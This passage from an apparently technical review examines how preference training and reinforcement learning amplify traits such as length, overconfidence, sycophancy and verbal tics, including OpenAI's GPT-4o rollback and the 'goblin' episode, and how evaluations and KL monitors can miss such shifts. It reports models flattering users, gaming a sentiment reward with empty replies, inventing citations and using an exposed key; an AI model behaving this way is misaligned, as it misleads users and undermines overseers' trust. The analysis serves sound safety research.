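Here |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The added term attributes part of each choice to length, so the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won. With α = 0.01, a value they used for the dialogues, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the quantity inside σ. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, almost three times as high.

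Policies trained with this loss wrote answers only slightly longer than the fine-tuned model's, and the lengths stayed within the range of the data. Park and colleagues also compared corrected policies, trained with a large β, to ordinary DPO policies, trained with a small β, whose answers had the same average length. The corrected policies' win rates were higher by nearly 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model in KL divergence, so a policy can change a lot without writing longer answers.

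We can't tell from the corrected loss whether the extra length came from the labels or from DPO itself. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can affect the loss more than a short one even if the labels are neutral. Separating these causes would require training with the same loss on balanced labels.

### Correcting one bias can shift another trait

If a reward favors several traits, removing the reward for one may change the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a length penalty to an otherwise ordinary training run. The run started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a released model that was already post-trained, and used a recent Skywork reward model.

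They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
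| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers and did not change multiple-choice accuracy. But with the larger penalty, the policies answered fewer trivia questions correctly while stating more confidence in their answers. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and stated confidence stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction had worked.

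Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. They argue that a length penalty removes hedging, and that reward models tend to reward confident wording as a sign of quality. They didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence affected these runs. Confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new gap between them came from the drop in accuracy. That drop varied between seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy was 29% to 52%. The drop may have another cause, such as the policy writing less before it settles on an answer.

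The theory offers a simpler reason to expect side effects. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal among the reference model's answers, and the reward is linear in both. Then a penalty of λ per token changes the average confidence of the ideal policy by

−β · λ · Cov(length, confidence)

If longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, so the length penalty raises confidence even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence.

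The same reasoning applies to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about conflicts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could make them more common. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs, but the test measured whether policies abandoned correct answers, which is a different behavior from siding with the poster.

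The covariance is a property of the reference model, so testing the reward model alone can't predict these side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four reference models and pairing each with the same reward and the same correction. Every test on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in all four cases, but the outcomes range from a clean improvement to a loss of quality. They also surveyed 30 published papers on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough about other traits to rule out such side effects.

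A correction can even fail on the trait it targets. One published method fits a curve of reward against length over many prompts and subtracts it from the reward. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One model went from mildly favoring longer answers (+0.065) to penalizing them more strongly (−0.138). The overall correlation includes differences between prompts, such as some questions needing longer answers than others. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning only compare answers to the same prompt. In one case, best-of-N accuracy on math problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

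In the runs without a penalty, average length rose only from 192 tokens to 204, whereas it more than doubled in the WebGPT experiment. This may be partly because some recent reward models no longer favor long answers. Other possible reasons are that the training was short, the starting model had already been through post-training, and answers couldn't exceed 256 tokens during training. The runs used only one combination of policy, reward model and dataset, so they show that large growth isn't inevitable, but not how common it is today.

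### Length bias in the loss function

Reinforcement learning code can also favor long answers even when the reward doesn't. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that GRPO's loss function may be partly why answers kept getting longer while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model.

For each answer, GRPO computes an advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The loss averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, which divides each answer's advantage equally among its tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token in the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also encourages short correct answers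 more than long ones.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the role of incorrect answers with a simpler training method. A version that used both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than a version that used only correct ones. The two versions had the same standard for correctness but used incorrect answers differently, so the comparison isolates part of the optimizer.

The size of the effect is in dispute. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect answers roughly balance in a single step of GRPO, so the bias has little influence there. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of the whole answer. It also points out that a model drifts toward longer answers when it is usually wrong and toward shorter ones when it is usually right.

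*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division by length in several open-source versions of PPO, and gives the TRL library as a typical case. Singhal and colleagues used TRL in their older experiments on verbosity, so their policies may have had this bias too. But it can't be the main cause of the growth in length they observed, because they report no growth with the harmlessness reward, and answers became shorter with balanced labels on Stack. Dividing by length may still have added to the growth where the reward already favored long answers.

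### When the starting model supplies the trait

Training can also make a trait common even though no one preferred it, because the starting model already had it. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of general mathematical text and several question-and-answer datasets. The researchers knew exactly which kinds of answers each model had seen, and in what proportions. Reinforcement learning then amplified one kind and nearly eliminated the others.

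No labelers took part, so a human preference for one format can't explain the result. The result is consistent with the covariance theorem if answers in the winning format were more often correct, because rewarding correct answers would then also reinforce that format. The experiment controls what the model learned before reinforcement learning and shows that the outcome depends on that earlier training. It is weaker evidence about preference training, where the reward is a learned score and answers differ more subtly.

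*Spurious Rewards* (2025) goes further by making the reward uninformative. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on a set of math problems by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewards based on correct answers. Before training, the model reasoned in computer code in 65% of its answers, and training with uninformative rewards raised that share to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models often did not improve with the same training.

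A random reward has no covariance with any trait, so the theory predicts no change on average. The paper attributes the change to the algorithm's clipping, which limits the size of each update and can favor answers that are already likely. In this case, the optimizer and the starting model are enough to amplify a trait. Researchers who see a trait grow during reinforcement learning therefore can't conclude that the reward favored it unless they also train with a reward that carries no information about the trait, for comparison.

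### Sycophancy from neutral data

Blank and colleagues examined similar alternative explanations for sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. By reversing the preference labels, they had shown that the sycophancy depended on which model's answers were labeled as preferred. They had not shown what the policy learned from those answers, none of which gave in to a mistaken user.

A language model rated how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view and found agreement in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the preferred answers were not more agreeable by this measure. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. This corresponds to an average lead of about 2.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale for the answer that did not endorse the mistake. Someone auditing the labels would therefore have predicted that training would reduce sycophancy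 rather than increase it.

Blank and colleagues then varied the models that wrote the answers. They kept the prompts the same and trained 15 new policies on answers from different pairs of models, drawn from nine models in three families. A policy's rate of giving way rose with ln(s₊/s₋), where s₊ is the rate for the model that wrote the preferred answers and s₋ is the rate for the model that wrote the rejected ones. This log ratio explained 76% of the variation in the rate between policies.

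The logarithm comes from DPO's objective. If one model writes every preferred answer and a second writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. The policy therefore moves toward whatever the first model does more often than the second. Apparently this includes behavior that the training prompts never bring out.

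The same data had a similar effect on another model. Tülu 3's official preference data came from a varied pool of models and had not made Tülu 3 more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B write all the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B all the rejected ones. After DPO on the new pairs, the policy gave way more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model. The starting model and prompts were unchanged, which suggests that the answers caused the increase.

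They also kept the data the same and changed the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Imitating a sycophantic model therefore explains part of the effect, and the contrast with a less sycophantic model explains much of the rest. The effect here depends on both the data and the training objective, but not on human preferences.

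Removing the examples responsible for sycophancy proved difficult. Blank and colleagues used the model's activations to look for pairs in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one in the same direction as the model's behavior had changed during DPO. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs found this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior, but removing 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy. Another method selected the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage sycophancy, but under OLMo 3's own training settings, a policy trained on them was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

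The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the full dataset, were enough to match the sycophancy of the released DPO checkpoint. These results cover models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one test, in which users object to answers to factual multiple-choice questions. Larger models might learn differently from the same kind of data.

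## Two cases in deployed ChatGPT models

Outsiders rarely learn enough about a commercial model's training to trace one of its habits to a cause. OpenAI has published explanations for two of ChatGPT's habits. In April 2025, ChatGPT agreed with users excessively, and that November, OpenAI noticed that it was using the word "goblin" increasingly often. OpenAI attributed each habit at least partly to a reward it had added for another purpose.

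### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

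The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

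The theory shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. In an invented example, the primary reward scores correcting a mistaken user 0.10 higher than agreeing, and the thumbs reward scores agreeing 0.40 higher than correcting. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the combined reward favors correction by 0.05, and the ideal policy at β = 10 lowers agreement from 20% to 13%. If it has 30% of the weight, the combined reward favors agreement by 0.05, and the ideal policy raises agreement from 20% to 29%. Agreement is more than twice as high with the larger weight, even though neither reward has changed.

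Thumbs ratings also differ from ordinary preference data because users rate a single answer instead of comparing two, and they rate answers to their own prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues made a similar conjecture about shared mistakes. The GPT-4o update fits both ideas but doesn't test them, because nobody has reported the same training with ratings from people who didn't write the prompts.

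OpenAI's two posts give no sycophancy rates from before or after the update, and no results from a version trained without the thumbs reward, so we don't know how large the amplification was or how much of it came from user feedback. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the update passed its checks

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of prompts, had experienced staff talk with it, ran safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. Results on the fixed tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model.

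The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. That training should improve the model's ratings whether it made the model more helpful or more flattering.

The staff who talked with the model came closest to finding the problem. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages it, but none of the release evaluations tracked it.

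OpenAI weighed these impressions against its favorable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It monitored early usage and feedback over the following weekend, and the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

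Some respected people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees and attributes the episode to an error in training and evaluation. He argues that researchers are used to improving measurable scores, so many good scores can easily outweigh a vague impression. OpenAI's account supports this explanation, though the company has an obvious interest in it.

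### The rise of "goblin"

The goblin case is much better quantified. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

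The post gives only these relative increases, so "goblin" may still have been very rare. OpenAI did not find its prevalence especially alarming at the time.

A slight bias can produce such an increase. For a rare word, a rise of 175% multiplies the odds by about 2.75, which requires β times the reward gap to be about 1. At β = 25, the value in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, the gap would be 0.04, equivalent to labelers preferring answers with the word 51% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published its β or the scale of its rewards, so this calculation shows only how small a bias can be and still produce such an increase.

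In March 2026, both OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times that of all other responses combined.

That concentration doesn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt could have led the model to mention goblins without any special reward. The prompt instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension through playful language. OpenAI says the prompt partly explains the quirkiness.

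To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score answers with those words higher than answers without them.

This was the right comparison because reinforcement learning also favors some answers to a prompt over others. However, the 76.2% figure is the share of datasets that leaned toward creature words, and it doesn't measure how strongly they leaned. It also doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of other traits. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, so it may have been rewarded for playfulness in general. Under the covariance theorem, the word would become more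 common in either case, because a trait only has to accompany higher rewards to spread.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 5% with the prompt, it would have risen from about 0.01% to 0.05% without it.

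The idealized theory leaves out this kind of spread between prompts. If training had raised the log-odds of the word by roughly the same amount under every prompt, we would expect similar relative increases. The absolute increase would then be much smaller without the Nerdy prompt, and easy to overlook in any single conversation.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit from one model to the next. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in its answers. If developers use those answers for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns the word by imitation before its own reinforcement learning begins.

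OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins increased again from GPT-5.4.

The loop makes it harder to choose a baseline. If fine-tuning had already taught GPT-5.5 to mention goblins, comparing the model before and after its own reinforcement learning would miss that part of the increase. The stage-by-stage studies of sycophancy have the same problem because other companies' trained models wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

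OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored them and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

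People found this instruction in the Codex system prompt in the week after GPT-5.5's release, before OpenAI had explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Some users had already noticed the habit. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* quotes one who found that the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins" when connected to OpenClaw, a tool for running autonomous agents.

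An instruction like this hides a habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for people who want Codex to mention goblins again.

### What the goblin case can show

OpenAI has good but not experimental evidence for its explanation. It found a reward that favored the words, saw mentions rise while that reward was in use, and found the words in later training data. It did not report training the same model again without the reward. The drop after Nerdy's retirement doesn't show that the reward was the cause, because retiring the personality also removed the prompt that encouraged playful language.

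Researchers outside OpenAI can study part of the process in small models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper on how habits learned in one context appear in others, includes a fine-tuning dataset of answers that mention goblins. Qwen3-4B generated the answers under a system prompt that opens like the Nerdy one and adds an instruction to include a goblin every time. In one example, a user asks for the time in Perth and gets a piece of goblin wisdom. Such a dataset can help researchers test how imitation spreads a habit, but not how the habit began, because it contains no reward.

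The main limit of the goblin case is that OpenAI doesn't say it learned the reward from human preferences. It says it designed the reward to encourage the Nerdy personality, and the scores could have come from, for example, a language model following a written description of that personality. The case is therefore strong evidence that training can amplify a bias in a reward, but not necessarily a bias in people's judgments. The thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update did come from people, but we have no measure of the bias in those ratings or of the resulting change in behavior.

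### Why the available statistics didn't stop the releases

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, none of its many statistics measured sycophancy. The only warning came from the unquantified impressions of a few testers. Approval ratings favored the update despite its sycophancy.

OpenAI could easily have counted the word "goblin" before it launched GPT-5.1, but nobody had a reason to choose that word. It found the increase after the launch, through complaints about a different trait and one researcher's chance encounters with the word. It then had the right statistic, but a rise in a rare, harmless word is hardly a reason to withdraw a model. OpenAI did not find the cause until after it launched GPT-5.4, about four months later. If it had audited its rewards in November, it might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5.

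The word "goblin" is also easier to count than sycophancy. A program can find every use of the word, but identifying sycophancy requires judging what the user should have been told. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that counting stock phrases can't replace that judgment. A model can praise a question and still correct the mistake in it, or endorse the mistake without using a stock phrase.

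### What developers now measure before release

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes the sycophancy tests. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models 0.052, and the one that reasons before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the faster model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

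The GPT-4o score is for the version current in August, so it doesn't measure how sycophantic the withdrawn update was. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. If the same automated grader produced both the reward and the test results, some of the improvement could come from answers that score better without being less sycophantic. The GPT-4o update had the same problem because OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both training and testing.

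In May 2025, OpenAI's work on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. OpenAI has since added a test set for it, which the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes.

A newer method tests a model on real conversations before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then check the new answers for unwanted behavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast the rates of 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of the model whose mentions of goblins led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward.

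Their typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. When a behavior's rate changed by at least that much between models, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But they missed an increase in answers that encourage emotional reliance, a behavior closely related to the GPT-4o episode. The previous model gave such answers at a rate of 12.6 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 32.1.

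The list of 20 behaviors includes presenting uncertain information as certain, reinforcing a user's delusions and asking for needless confirmation. It has no categories for general sycophancy, answer length or repeated words. The pipeline also searches for new problems, but only for misaligned behavior, and a goblin metaphor hardly counts as misaligned. OpenAI says the method could be applied to any property of a model's answers that isn't too rare. Once the new answers exist, counting the words in them would take very little computation.

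*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another approach, which uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehavior from how users respond to answers. This could detect an annoying habit such as overfamiliarity. It seems less suited to detecting flattery, since people who enjoy being flattered have no reason to object, and the users who A/B tested the GPT-4o update liked it.

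Anthropic also measures sycophancy before release. Wu and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of eight developers up to October 1, 2026. They report that Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and has an automated auditor score each model from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over roughly 4,000 investigations, and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. These averages can't show whether sycophancy became rarer or milder. Google's model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash assess tone only in refusals, which leaves out most ordinary conversations.

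There is much less published evidence on stock words and phrases. In September 2026, OpenAI addressed stock terminology and awkward phrasing in two of its GPT-6 models, giving side-by-side examples but not how often the problems occurred. On its release page for Opus 5.5, Anthropic responded to complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing. Wu and colleagues describe no investigation at Anthropic or Google like OpenAI's goblin investigation, which traced a verbal habit to a particular reward.

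Wu and colleagues recommend that developers report two rates for each pattern: the share of answers that contain it, and the share in which it is unnecessary or inappropriate. The difference matters for words like "frog", which a simple count would have flagged along with "goblin". The second rate takes more work to measure because people or a model must read the answers in context, and they present it as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

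OpenAI has also begun to report misbehavior sooner, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed the problem. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports under this policy, published in September 2026, which cover conduct such as inventing a citation or trying to use an exposed access key. OpenAI took about five months to disclose the goblin increase it had found in November. Under a policy like this one, outsiders could have learned of it while the cause was still unknown.

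## Why many outputs can reveal a shift that one output cannot

If a user tells an assistant about a bad day, advice to see a therapist may be sensible. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic paper, reports that many of its early policies gave such advice whenever a user expressed any displeasure. One of these replies could pass for ordinary caution, just as OpenAI thought a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem is how often such replies appear, which has to be measured over many answers.

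### From one answer to a thousand

Suppose a trait appears in 5% of a model's answers before an update and 8% afterwards. An answer with the trait is then 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 times as likely if the model has changed as if it hasn't. Multiplying the prior odds of a change by this likelihood ratio raises a 10% probability to only 15%. An answer without the trait has a likelihood ratio of 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97, which is very slight evidence against a change.

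The ratios of independent answers multiply, so their logarithms add. If the rate really is 8%, the average logarithm per answer is

0.08 · ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 · ln(0.92/0.95) = 0.0081

At that pace, the expected total reaches ln 20, or odds of 20 to 1 for the change, after about 370 answers.

That calculation assumes we know both rates exactly. Usually we have to estimate them by drawing n answers from each model and comparing the observed rates. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. If it also has 80% power, it detects a real difference of a stated size 80% of the time. To achieve both, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The first number is the threshold for significance, and the second leaves room for an unlucky sample. Solving for n gives

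n = 2.80² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 5% and p₂ = 8%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or just over 1,050 answers from each model. We would expect about 53 answers with the trait from the old model and 84 from the new one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version of this formula that also covers repeated answers to the same question.

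Detecting a change in the use of a rare word takes a much larger sample. The use of "goblin" rose by 175% after one ChatGPT launch, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If we assume 1 in 10,000 answers contained the word before the launch, the new rate is 2.75 in 10,000, and the formula gives a sample size of about 96,000 answers from each model. Those samples would contain only about 10 and 26 answers with the word, so the formula's normal approximation is rough.

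The number of answers needed depends heavily on the assumed starting rate. At 1 in 1,000, about 9,600 answers would be enough, while 1 in a million would require about 9.6 million. In each case, the old model's sample contains about ten answers with the word. For a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users, 9.6 million answers is a small sample, but an outside researcher who pays for each answer could hardly collect that many.

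### Why a KL penalty or monitor can miss the shift

Developers already use the KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from the reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the expected evidence that the policy, rather than the reference model, wrote a text, when the policy did write it. The 0.0081 above is the same quantity for a reader who sees only whether an answer has the trait.

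A reader who sees only that can't tell the models apart better than one who sees the whole text. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, uses this fact to derive a lower bound on the full divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ p₂ · ln(p₂/p₁) + (1 − p₂) · ln((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))

Moving a trait from 5% to 8% therefore requires at least 0.008 nats, and moving it from 5% to 50% requires at least 0.83. A policy can achieve these minimums by making answers with the trait more common without changing anything else about the answers. The ideal policy does this when the reward depends only on the trait.

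Actual policies usually move much further. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the PPO runs had target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. The Anthropic paper gives a typical range of below 100 nats. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a main budget of about 0.3 nats per token, which would be 60 nats for a 200-token answer. In a run that ends at 6 nats, the rise from 5% to 8% could account for as little as 0.13% of the total divergence.

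The result is similar for best-of-N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates its divergence as ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 nats for N = 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls this expression an upper bound. If the reward depended only on the trait, best-of-14 would raise the trait's rate from 5% to 51%, with a divergence of at most 1.7 nats.

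As with the earlier rise from 30% to 50%, a penalty on such small amounts has little effect. The Anthropic researchers used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that value, the penalty for raising a trait from 5% to 50% could be as little as 0.00083 units of reward. A reward gap of 0.002 between outputs with and without the trait would outweigh it.

Monitoring the divergence has its own problems. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the simplest estimate from sampled answers has high variance and can even be negative. If the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities are normally distributed with a mean of 6 nats, their standard deviation is about 3.5. Detecting an increase of 0.008 nats between two checkpoints would then take nearly 3 million answers from each, whereas counting the trait takes about 1,050. *Catastrophic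 Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target. The divergence then stays near the target even if the trait becomes much more common.

Gao and colleagues warn that small, well-targeted changes can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget. In one example, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to give empty replies, because the student then also replied with nothing and received a neutral score. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, since those made later ones easy to predict. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but empty replies were at least as frequent. Cohen and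 colleagues therefore recommend looking at the total divergence rather than the average per token.

A developer who has the probabilities from both the policy and the reference model can sometimes tell the two apart from a single text. If the KL divergence between them is 6 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. But any substantial training produces a gap like this, and the gap doesn't identify which trait has changed. Evidence about one trait builds up over many answers because KL divergence adds up over independent samples, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) notes. A shift of 0.008 nats per answer becomes 8.5 nats over 1,050 answers.

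### Making the comparison fair

The sample-size formula assumes that the two sets of answers differ only in which model wrote them. The simplest way to ensure this is to give both models the same prompts and settings. This can also reduce the number of prompts needed, because the two models tend to show a trait on the same prompts. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models on each prompt and then averaging the differences.

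Suppose the trait appears only on a fifth of prompts, where its rate rises from 25% to 40%. The overall rates are still 5% and 8%, but the paired analysis needs about 780 prompts instead of 1,050. With ten answers from each model to every prompt, about 106 prompts would be enough. Those 1,060 answers per model are not independent, since ten answers to one prompt give little information about other prompts. Related questions cause the same problem. For a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions.

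The reference model should stay fixed over a series of updates. Suppose three updates raise a rate from 5% to 6%, then 7%, then 8%. With 1,050 answers from each model, comparing each version with the previous one would detect each step only 14–17% of the time, but comparing the last version with the original would detect the full rise 80% of the time.

Even with identical prompts, the server can affect a model's scores. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran the same unmodified model on different servers, and its scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points. That is as large as the shift in our example, so the two models being compared should run on the same server. Kaplan also had each model answer the same questions twice, then tested the difference between the two sets of answers. On one group of questions, the 95% confidence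 interval for that difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Measuring a trait such as sycophancy also requires a grader, often another language model. The grader's mistakes shrink the measured difference between the two models even if it makes the same mistakes on both, the case in which Kaplan argues that its biases cancel. A grader that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other answers would measure rates of 6.4% and 9.0% instead of 5% and 8%, which raises the number of answers needed from each model to about 1,600. For a trait found in 1 in 10,000 answers, that grader's false flags would outnumber the real cases by about 200 to 1.

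A shift can also affect only some users. Suppose a trait rises from 5% to 20% for a group that receives 2.5% of all answers, and stays at 5% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 5.4%, and detecting that takes about 55,000 answers from each model. Testing that group separately takes only about 72 per model. Developers therefore need separate tests for groups such as users with a particular personality or language.

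### When the prompts change instead of the model

Counts from ordinary use can also change because people ask for different things. In this invented example, the model is exactly the same in both months:

| Type of prompt | Trait rate | Share of prompts in May | Share in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical question | 2% | 80% | 60% |
| Personal advice | 17% | 20% | 40% |
| All prompts | | 5% overall trait rate | 8% overall trait rate |

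With enough answers, a test would correctly find that the overall rate had risen, but the model did not cause the rise. A change in the mix of prompts can also hide a real increase in the trait. If the trait rates on the two types of prompt rose to 3% and 25.5% in July while personal advice fell to 10% of prompts, the overall rate would drop to about 5.3%.

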